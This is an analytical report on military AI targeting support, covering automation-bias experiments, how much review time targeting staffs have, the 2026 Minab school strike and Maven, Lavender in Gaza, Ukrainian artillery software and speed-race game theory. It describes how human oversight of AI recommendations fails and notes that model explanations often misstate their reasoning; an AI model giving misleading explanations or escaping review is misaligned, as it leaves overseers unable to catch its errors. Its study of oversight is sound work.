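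A 2014 meta-analysis tested for a similar trade-off in 18 experiments from aviation, process control and other fields. It ranked the systems within each experiment by how much they did for their users, then calculated the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between automation and results. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation usually helped while it worked. When the automation failed completely and people had to do the job by hand, the average was −0.34. It was −0.90 in experiments where the extra automation went beyond analysing information to choosing an action, but that figure seems to rest on only two experiments.

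Taking over by hand is also different from catching a mistake, because an operator can see that a system has stopped, but a wrong recommendation looks like a right one. The meta-analysis's closest measure of catching mistakes was situation awareness, which covered how well people understood what was happening and whether they followed wrong advice or missed events the machine hadn't flagged. Situation awareness got worse with more automation, with an average correlation of −0.29, but only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a decline, and two found an improvement.

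Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. A command post is a complex workplace, so the correlations are more useful as a reason to scrutinize software that recommends actions than as a forecast of how many mistakes a targeting staff will miss.

### How readily people change their answers

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a robot partner whose advice was random. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike causes, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared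 without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, rated their confidence, heard whether the robot agreed, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

When the robot's identification differed from theirs, 135 students reversed their own 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In a second experiment, 423 American adults recruited online reversed theirs 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their identifications 65.1% of the time even when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box.

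The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, but they never learned which answers were right, so they had no good way to tell that its advice was worthless. The online participants rated it better at the task than themselves, and anyone who believes that should usually follow its advice. The experiment therefore measures what people assume about an unproven machine more than whether they ignore signs of failure. This is still relevant to war, because a targeting staff may wait days to learn what it hit, or never find out.

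Participants kept some judgement. They were more likely to change their first answer if it was wrong, and less likely if they had identified civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. If so, the worry that machine advice will lead officers into strikes is somewhat overstated, at least for officers who form their own view first.

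Horowitz and Kahn found a lower rate of switching in a much larger group. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds. In most of the test rounds, they received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then change their answer. The advice could be wrong. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

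That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with participants, so they had no reason to switch. Counted the same way, the rates in the two robot experiments would be about 30% and 35%, so the results are closer than they first appear. Most of Horowitz and Kahn's participants also weren't good at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. It makes sense for people who are almost guessing to accept advice from a well-tested source, but a trained aircraft spotter might have much better grounds for refusing it.

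### Deadlines and trained staff

Holbrook and colleagues set no time limit for answers. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones, and people switched their answers more often in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from AI. But the harder rounds always came second, and their images hid all of an aircraft's identifying features rather than some, so the results can't show how much the shorter time limit mattered. Horowitz and Kahn regarded the effect of time limits as well established by earlier research and did not set out to test it.

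In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) varied the time available more directly, by tightening the time requirements towards the end of a mission in which participants planned simulated strikes with an automated aid. Participants then used the aid significantly more often, but did not significantly change their approach to the problem. The main finding is about how often people used the aid, and using a good aid more often may be the best response to a deadline.

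None of these military simulations varied time pressure alone and then counted how many of the machine's mistakes people caught. The argument that people catch fewer mistakes when hurried combines two separate findings, that they use automation more under time pressure and that they often follow it when it is wrong. The conclusion is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown and could be quite different for people who do the work every day.

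Studies of trained people suggest that experience does not eliminate the problem. In Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. They were also more confident about working without the automation when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, which suggests they had noticed its faults but could not fully compensate for them. They tended to do worse when it missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, though the difference was marginal. Experts took part in three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and their presence did not noticeably alter the trade-off.

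### Language models and floods of alerts

Language models make mistakes harder to catch because they can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes January 2026 research from the Wharton business school on what the researchers call "cognitive surrender", in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. In a Princeton paper from February, a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as showing them only confirming evidence would.

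Neither finding comes from officers checking targets. Officers may be more careful because they are trained and accountable for their decisions, but in war they also have reasons to hurry. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that about two weeks into a conflict, planners have worked through their prepared targets and commanders begin demanding new ones. Officers may therefore check these new targets less carefully than the prepared ones. The official also thought the rush to deploy the models might explain why the Pentagon had not arranged to monitor their effects on users.

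Reviewers may also assume that somebody else has tested the software. According to the same article, an official at Anthropic said the company worried most that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Horowitz and Kahn's participants relied more on an adviser when they read that it had been extensively tested. An officer who wrongly assumes that software has been extensively tested because headquarters issued it could trust it too much for much the same reason.

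The volume of output creates a separate difficulty. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) uses the example of a submarine fire control technician, who helps track other vessels and plan the use of weapons. In the paper's concept, the technician also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly 1,000 devices. An AI system investigates anomalies and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review. Alerts about a possible intruder, an outdated printer and a full disk appear in the same list. Some alerts never clear, because the crew can't fix the cause at sea or because the fault came with the system.

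After enough useless alerts, the technician may reasonably conclude that the display isn't worth checking. Conklin and colleagues cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and said 83% were false. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day are real, and teams that chose which ones to examine at random would miss roughly 510 of them. Vectra sells tools for this problem and the teams were not at war, but the figures show that human review can fail because people ignore the machine's alerts, as well as because they trust it too much and approve every verdict.

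### Remedies and the time they take

The Army's hopes imply that an officer would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Any remedy for missed machine mistakes has to use some of those 72 seconds, other people's time or preparation time before the battle.

Training mostly takes up preparation time. In a flight simulation with students, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Warning people that the machine's advice can be wrong evidently did not help them look for what it had missed. Letting trainees experience automation failures may work better. Earlier research found that this changed how people used automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training.

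Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge of AI may even make things worse. In their statistical model, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Among people who had done badly in practice, accurate use of the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. Participants had this background before the study, so other differences between them might explain the pattern. Still, a one-hour introduction to a new tool could plausibly leave officers more trusting of it. Four hours of practice a month for each member of a 20-person cell would take 80 working hours, but would not lengthen decisions in battle.

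Showing uncertainty takes little time, but general warnings seem to have little effect. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments announced that it was fallible, and most people still deferred to it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who were told that the algorithm was still being tested switched only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who were told it was well tested. A separate estimate for each recommendation would be more useful, because it could show an officer which ones to check most carefully. If ten of the 50 decisions in an hour were marked as doubtful, the officer could spend three minutes on each of them and 45 seconds on each of the others and still finish within the hour. But people often misread graphics that show probability, and an officer who follows the estimates will spend the least time on wrong recommendations that the software rated as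 likely to be correct.

Some systems deliberately delay the machine's answer so that people think first, or show it only when people ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust while people planned healthy meals, and they propose testing the measures on life-and-death decisions. Their own participants, and those of Horowitz and Kahn, committed to an answer before getting advice, yet many abandoned it. Thinking before consulting the software, as Wilcox and Metcalf recommend, may therefore not help much when a staff is unsure of its own answer.

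Adding 30 seconds to each decision would reduce an officer's output from 50 decisions an hour to 35. A planning staff can often accept that, especially if the lost decisions were of little value, but a ship's crew with half a minute before a missile arrives can't.

Skitka and colleagues found that adding a second reviewer, the usual precaution in offices, did not help. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong directives and to miss events the automation had not flagged. If two reviewers each miss 60% of mistakes independently, both will miss only 36%. If they look at the same screen and share the same assumptions, the figure will be closer to 60%. A second officer who can see that the first has approved a target has a further reason to check less carefully.

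Having a second officer check each decision independently slows a cell down. If every decision needs two officers for 72 seconds each, a 20-person cell makes 500 decisions an hour instead of 1,000. The check takes even longer if the second officer has to consult a separate source, such as a list of hospitals or a different sensor. That may be a good use of time for a planned strike on a building, where one mistake could kill dozens of people, but it may not be for every tank in an armoured column.

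Machines can check some machine output far faster than people can. For instance, a simple rule could take a fraction of a second to reject the plan from the Air Force trials that relied on an infrared weapon despite cloud, and it would work as well on the thousandth plan as on the first. But somebody has to anticipate the mistake and write the rule, and the rule needs accurate weather data. A second language model could look for mistakes nobody had anticipated, although it might miss the same ones as the first model. Reading the first model's explanation is not a reliable substitute for checking its answer, since research cited by Conklin and colleagues found that such explanations often don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

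Conklin and colleagues propose software that decides what a submarine technician should review. It would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already records, without sensors on anyone's body. A torpedo in the water, more than 15 tracked contacts or three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load. The software would then handle more low-risk alerts by itself and show the technician only the most doubtful step in a risky case. It would show more if the submarine had an open connection to an outside network, which would make it more exposed to attack. In quieter periods the technician would review more cases in full, which would help to preserve their skill.

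The design directly addresses the shortage of time, but Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the technician could learn to approve whatever remains on the screen. They would log every hidden alert for later audit and require the technician to review a sample of cases periodically. They have not tested any of this, and they say it is a hypothesis that a submarine's data can predict how well its crew reviews alerts.

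Compulsory samples would take time too. If the software handled 1,000 alerts a day and the technician had to review 5% of them at two minutes each, the reviews would take an hour and 40 minutes a day, but they would give the crew some idea of how often the software was wrong. If supervisors secretly added known mistakes to the sample, they could also compare how many the technician caught on quiet and busy watches, a comparison missing from the targeting experiments.

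## What happened to the time saved in real targeting

Unlike participants in a simulation, targeting staffs in a war have real deadlines and can kill people if they miss a machine's mistake, but outsiders rarely learn how they spent their time. When software saves a staff several hours, its commander can use them to check targets more closely or to strike more targets. Commanders faced that choice on a large scale in the US campaign against Iran in 2026, and their forces destroyed a school on the first day.

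### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The fullest account of how they chose those targets is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that in past conflicts staffs had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, partly because they had to work out how each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, staffs used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

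A thousand targets in a day is an average of one strike every 86 seconds, but each target can get more review time than that because many people can check targets at once. If 50 reviewers worked around the clock, they would have 1,200 working hours that day, or 72 minutes per target. Three days of the same work before the attack would add more than three and a half hours per target. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000 in a 16-hour day, however, each would get 58 seconds. The scrutiny each target received therefore can't be worked out from the target count alone. It depends on how many people reviewed the list, how long they had and how they divided their attention, and the Pentagon has not published any of this.

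The phrase "hours to minutes" is also easy to misread, because it describes preparing lists, not studying each target. Suppose ten people used to take eight hours to prepare a list of 1,000 targets. Software that did the job instantly would free 80 working hours, or just under five minutes per target. That is too short to get a new satellite picture but long enough to search the internet for what stands at a location, which might have been enough in Minab.

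Some evidence suggests that the number of strikes rose. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, found that attacks on Iran hit more sites in the opening days than other recent US or Israeli campaigns did, including the one in Gaza, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Critics of automation would expect this, but the number also reflects how many missiles and aircraft were available and the aim of paralysing Iran's forces before they could respond, so it doesn't show how large the campaign would have been without Maven. Reports also disagree on how much of the target list the software proposed. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, says it generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts its suggestions at roughly 1,000.

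### How the school stayed on the list

US records still listed the site of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school as a facility of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The land had once belonged to a Guard base, and satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and social media accounts.

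An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in 2019. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the analyst entered it in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB, the database the United States uses to develop targets (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but none updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter changes by hand. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

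Updating such records takes far longer than making a list from them. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old target records there and needed more than a year to finish the critical ones. In February 2026, talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, which left staffs days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. Maven could help them assemble the list faster, but that would not update the old records in it.

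Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about intelligence that needed re-verification, and that senior officers set the alerts aside. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's report, gives the reason as "expediency". Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing a target that might move, but less sense if it is hitting civilians, because a building can become a school while its coordinates stay correct.

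CNN's sources said that the decision contributed directly to the strike, but the published accounts don't state that the Minab record itself carried an alert. It may well have, since much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. In a hypothetical case where 400 of 1,000 records carried alerts and each took an hour to re-verify, 50 reviewers could clear them in eight hours, so ignoring every alert would save one working day. It would save more if each check required a fresh image.

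US doctrine also provides for optional target vetting, in which officials review any disagreement about what a target is and any new imagery of it. However, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether it used this process.

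No one from Central Command's civilian-harm team looked at the site either. These teams map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Hegseth had cut them heavily, and Central Command's fell from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that the review was missing partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about Minab. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and one of the few people to speak under his own name, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped his office from updating the list of protected sites, which people there already knew was out of date. More staff might therefore have caught the error, but only if they looked beyond that list.

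### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. Teachers had begun phoning parents to collect their children because of the bombing in Tehran.

Counts of the dead vary. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the figure from Minab's prosecutor, which includes an unborn child. Airwars spent months matching names to public records and identified 157 people. Of the other two figures in the table, one comes from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency, in *Iran's military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood*, and the other from Iranian state media quoted by The New Arab.

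| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |
| Mehr News Agency | 175 | No exact figure |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by The New Arab | 182 | 168 |

The 168 in the last row is probably the total number of people killed, which some outlets mistook for the number of children. The Associated Press and Military Times both report 168 people killed. If 168 is the total, press reports of "nearly 200" dead are also too high.

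The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike. Admiral Cooper ordered it and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command, who submitted the results in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would stay private until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that officials had still not named the causes of the strike. By comparison, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility within a month. President Trump has said he does not think the United States hit the school.

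Most of the account of how the strike happened therefore comes from anonymous sources, and some parts are better supported than others. Anyone can check the fence and the football pitch in commercial satellite images. Several news organisations have reported the analyst's discovery, though their sources may overlap. The claim that officers ignored alerts comes from CNN's three sources, and the claims about haste and reliance on Maven come mainly from the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. That legal conclusion does not establish which of the missed checks mattered most.

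### Old records, Maven or the deadline

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the view of former military officials, who were telling reporters within three weeks of the strike that people, not AI, had caused it. They said the school was on a target list compiled by hand over decades. Human reviewers would normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images of the site if something seemed odd. On this account, the staff used too little AI. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly struck coordinates it was given.

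This explains how the school came to be on the list. It also makes the popular theory that Maven misidentified a picture of the school as a naval base unlikely. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, but a strike on a building already in the database doesn't depend on identifying objects in images. The account's weakness is that the officials were describing what usually happens, and they spoke six months before people involved in the inquiry described what had happened in this case.

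Those people did blame Maven in part, or at least how Central Command used it, saying that some personnel relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If the accusation is right, staff took the absence of a warning to mean that a record was sound, which is an error of omission caused by automation bias. A spokesperson for Palantir told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the government's data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. The denial and the accusation can therefore both be true, since the software could do everything Palantir promised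 while its users relied on it to do more.

Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. Bloomberg describes people relying on software that failed to warn them, while CNN describes commanders ignoring the warnings that software gave. Both could be correct if the alerts appeared in the older targeting platform but not in Maven, or if senior officers saw them and the staff who used Maven did not. The difference matters because a better warning system would help the people in Bloomberg's account but not those in CNN's.

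The officials also blamed the deadline. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. One of CNN's sources said the Pentagon was pressing everybody to work faster, according to Omni's *Källor*, a Swedish summary of the report. On this view, the hours Maven saved never became available for checking because they were needed to meet the administration's deadline.

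The published accounts don't show whether the staff would have checked more without Maven. They might have told the administration that they could prepare only 400 targets in time, which would mean the software made the larger assault possible. Or they might have produced the same 1,000 by dropping even more checks, in which case Maven prevented even less checking.

The evidence for old data is the strongest of the three, since the strike could hardly have happened as it did if someone had corrected the record in 2019. But every large target list contains errors, and reviewers exist to find them. Haste can explain why they failed in February 2026, but not why analysts left the record uncorrected for the previous seven years. The evidence for reliance on Maven is the weakest, because it depends on what unnamed staff believed about the software. The inquiry could settle much of this by publishing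 how long each reviewer had the Minab file open, whether an alert appeared on it, and what the commander knew when he approved the list.

### The check that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have suggested a similar automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps.

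Checks like these could turn saved time into closer review. If a program took ten seconds to compare each site with a public map, it would get through 1,000 sites in less than three hours. If it flagged 50 of them, fifty reviewers could each spend an hour on one site instead of dividing their attention among all 1,000. A public map is also useful because it is independent of the military's own records. Software that compared only the entries already in Maven would not have found the 2019 remark, which was in a system with no link to the targeting database.

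The only evidence that the new check works is one anonymous remark, with no figures for missed errors or false alarms. The check would also fail in the way CNN describes if commanders could ignore it. One solution would be to keep a flagged site off the list until a named officer had recorded a reason for clearing it, but an officer ordered to deliver 1,000 targets could still clear 50 flags in a few minutes.

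Software also cannot easily replace the people who resolve the flags. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If armed forces treat faster software as a reason to leave those posts empty, they will reduce review before anyone has decided how to use the time saved.

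### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza includes a figure for how long a reviewer spent on each target, which the Iranian case lacks. The Israeli army has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings to strike and another called Lavender to rate people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, a new system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them. The new rate of production was about 730 times the old one. Some of the increase must come from comparing a war with peacetime, when staff have little reason to hurry, but targets had clearly become much easier to produce.

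Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"*, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes how Israeli officers reviewed targets marked by the Lavender system. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, and handled dozens a day. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90% were right, and then approved general use of the list.

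Going by their account, the officers seem to have spent only 20 seconds on each name mainly because the army had decided the list was good enough and did not require them to examine the evidence behind each name. They seem to have had time for longer checks. An officer who handled 60 names a day at that speed would finish in 20 minutes, and at five minutes each he would finish in five hours. He may have had other duties, though, and the officers did describe pressure from above for more targets. The army had also decided to pursue junior militants in a way it had previously reserved for senior ones, and to accept more civilian deaths in each strike. Those decisions would have led to more killing however the lists were made, though the army could hardly have applied them to tens of thousands of people without software.

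The army disputed this account in a statement published by The Guardian. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the army's own restrictions. A rule requiring independent checks doesn't show how long officers spent on them, and the army did not publish review times that would refute the officers. The officers' account doesn't establish how common the 20-second approvals were. If it is accurate, it shows that a human can remain in the loop while doing almost no checking, but not that Lavender caused this, because the army changed its rules, targets and software within a few weeks of each other.

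### Artillery in Ukraine

Ukrainian gunners have used saved time differently, partly because their targets move. The Times of London reported in May 2022 that GIS Arta, a program written by Ukrainian developers, had cut the time between identifying a target and firing on it from about 20 minutes to one. A drone crew or forward observer enters the target's location, and the software helps assign a suitable gun nearby, replacing a series of calls between headquarters. Most of the time is saved by passing on information faster rather than by deciding faster what the target is.

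For a target that is about to leave, such a saving can improve both speed and checking. Suppose a Russian howitzer stays in place for ten minutes after it is spotted. If the targeting process takes 20 minutes, the shells land on an empty field. A one-minute process leaves nine minutes, so an officer could spend three of them rechecking the drone's video and still hit the gun. Officers may not use the time this way, however, and the crew firing on the howitzer will want to shoot and move if it fears return fire.

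Ukraine also had less opportunity to use the time saved to strike more targets, because it was short of shells. In early 2024, Bloomberg reported that the defence minister, Rustem Umerov, had told European counterparts in a letter that his forces could fire no more than 2,000 shells a day along the whole front. If each target takes ten shells, that is enough for 200 targets a day, however quickly the software can assign guns to them. A commander with so few shells has a reason to check that each target is worth hitting, which an American commander with plenty of missiles and a list of 1,000 sites may lack.

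Camouflage also seems to limit automatic targeting. Matviyuk, who has experience with drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged, and that it works better in large offensives against forces in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company the outlet spoke to said that a human operator makes the final decision to strike. The companies were describing their own products, and their statements do not show how long an operator takes to decide.

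The Ukrainian times come mostly from people who built or used the software. These times don't separate the software's effect from that of cheap drones, better radio links and gunners who had been at war since 2014, and they include no count of shells fired at the wrong target. A fair comparison would take batteries with similar drones and ammunition, some with the software and some without, and record how quickly each fired and how often it hit its intended target.

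## Whether faster forces push their opponents to speed up

The advantage of speed depends partly on how fast the opponent acts, so an opponent who speeds up can use up the time a force saves. Ukrainian gunners who can fire one minute after spotting a howitzer benefit only if the Russian crew stays put for longer than that. If Russian crews learn to leave after two minutes, the Ukrainians have only one minute to spare.

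Suppose two fleets in a standoff each need 20 minutes to work out what the other has done and respond. If one fleet cuts this to 10 minutes, it can act twice before the other responds. If both do, neither has an edge, and both have half as long to find out whether a radar contact is an attacker or an airliner.

### A two-player game

Suppose countries A and B can each keep their present pace or speed up by letting software act in some cases that now wait for a person. A country gains 3 points if it is faster than its opponent, loses 3 if it is slower, and loses 1 if it speeds up, because haste causes extra mistakes. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

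| | B keeps its pace | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its pace** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A speeds up** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B keeps its pace, A does better by speeding up (2 instead of 0). If B speeds up, A still does better by speeding up (−1 instead of −3). B faces the same choice, so both speed up and each ends with −1, although each would have had 0 if neither had changed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and speeding up is the dominant choice because it is better whatever the other side does. It is dominant when the gain from being faster (*G*) and the loss from being slower (*L*) are both greater than the harm from haste (*H*).

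This result assumes that each side chooses once, can't make a promise the other would believe, and can compete only on speed. It also assumes that hasty mistakes do little harm compared with falling behind. A ship's captain who expects to be attacked may accept that last assumption, but a government that also has to worry about starting a war by accident may not.

Officials don't always describe their choice as the prisoner's dilemma in the table, where A should speed up whatever B does. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote Bob Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, as saying in 2016 that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, except for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare. He added that the country might have to reconsider if a competitor delegated more to machines. Work described a country that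 prefers restraint as long as its rival is restrained too.

His position makes sense if being faster adds only 1 point, haste subtracts 2 and being slower subtracts 3. A country that speeds up alone gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by holding back. But if its rival has already sped up, it does better by following (−2) than by holding back (−3). Both sides can stay slow in this version, but a false report that one has sped up could make the other speed up.

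### Speed with its own value, and other ways to respond

Some speed is useful even if the opponent matches it. If two countries both get better at destroying missile launchers before they fire, fewer missiles hit either country's cities. However, each country then has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

Faster processing can also give people more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that autonomous systems in nuclear operations, used properly, could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis, but warn that fighting at machine speed could lead to unintended escalation. A ballistic missile may arrive ten minutes after launch. If staff need eight minutes to check a warning and software can do it reliably in two, automation increases the leader's time to decide from two minutes to eight. This benefit does not depend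 on being faster than an opponent, and the opponent is probably safer too if its rival's leader has time to recognise a false alarm.

A slower force can also make its opponent's speed less useful. Suppose an attacker can strike 40 sites an hour, and the defender keeps its ammunition in four large depots, which the attacker can hit in six minutes. If the defender spreads the same ammunition over 40 small sites, the attacker needs an hour and ten times as many strikes. The defender then needs longer lorry journeys and more guards, but doesn't have to make any decision faster.

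A force can also respond to a faster opponent by hiding. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a RAND proposal for "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys and other deception to conceal a force. An attacker that fires within a minute may waste its missiles sooner if the decoys are good. A force can also put its headquarters in bunkers that survive a first strike, so its commander doesn't have to respond at once, or attack in weather that grounds the enemy's drones. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out all these options, so it probably overstates how often a force has to match its opponent's speed.

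### Horowitz, Altmann and Sauer on stability

Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiment with Kahn, set out the case for concern in "When Speed Kills" (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2019). According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he examines how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and the stability of deterrence. He concentrates on the weapons' greater speed and the reduced human control over them in battle.

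NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can help a country win faster but can also make it lose faster. A government that expects to lose its air force in an afternoon has more reason to strike first than one that expects a war to last months and can wait while diplomats talk. Horowitz also said that leaders are more likely to automate parts of their nuclear forces if they doubt that those forces would survive an attack. A country could therefore respond to an opponent's fast conventional weapons by automating its nuclear ones, which would be far more dangerous than buying faster drones.

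Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, see two dangers in autonomous weapons. The first is an arms race, which they think is likely because autonomy is mostly software that others can copy or steal. The second is crisis instability, meaning the weapons give each side a reason to attack quickly during a confrontation.

In one hypothetical scenario, two swarms of armed drones are close to each other during a political crisis. Each swarm's software must respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second or risk losing the swarm. One program mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and evades or fires. The other program treats this as an attack and fires back, and the two countries may be at war before anyone has looked at the first image. Neither side can rehearse this, because neither can test its software against the other's.

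During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, including one from a training tape loaded into an early-warning system by mistake. People checked the warnings and did not retaliate. Altmann and Sauer point out that there was time to check because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. In their view, weapons that act within seconds would leave no time for this.

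They accept that this kind of escalation would not occur if only one side had such weapons, and this changes the game. Suppose that when both sides speed up, there is a 1% chance of an accidental war in which each would lose 1,000 points. The expected loss is 10 points, so each side's result when both speed up falls from −1 to −11. A country would still want to speed up if its rival stayed slow, but if its rival were already fast, it would do better to stay slow and accept −3. The danger of accidental war can therefore discourage a country from matching a fast rival, but it also encourages each country to commit early to speeding up, in the hope that the other will stay slow.

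No two countries had fought each other with such swarms when Altmann and Sauer wrote, so they rely mostly on historical comparisons. They offer no way to estimate the chance of a runaway exchange, which could be 1% or one in a million.

### Flash war and the flash crash

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls such an exchange a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says people can't intervene in trades that take milliseconds, and asks whether military systems could escalate in the same way.

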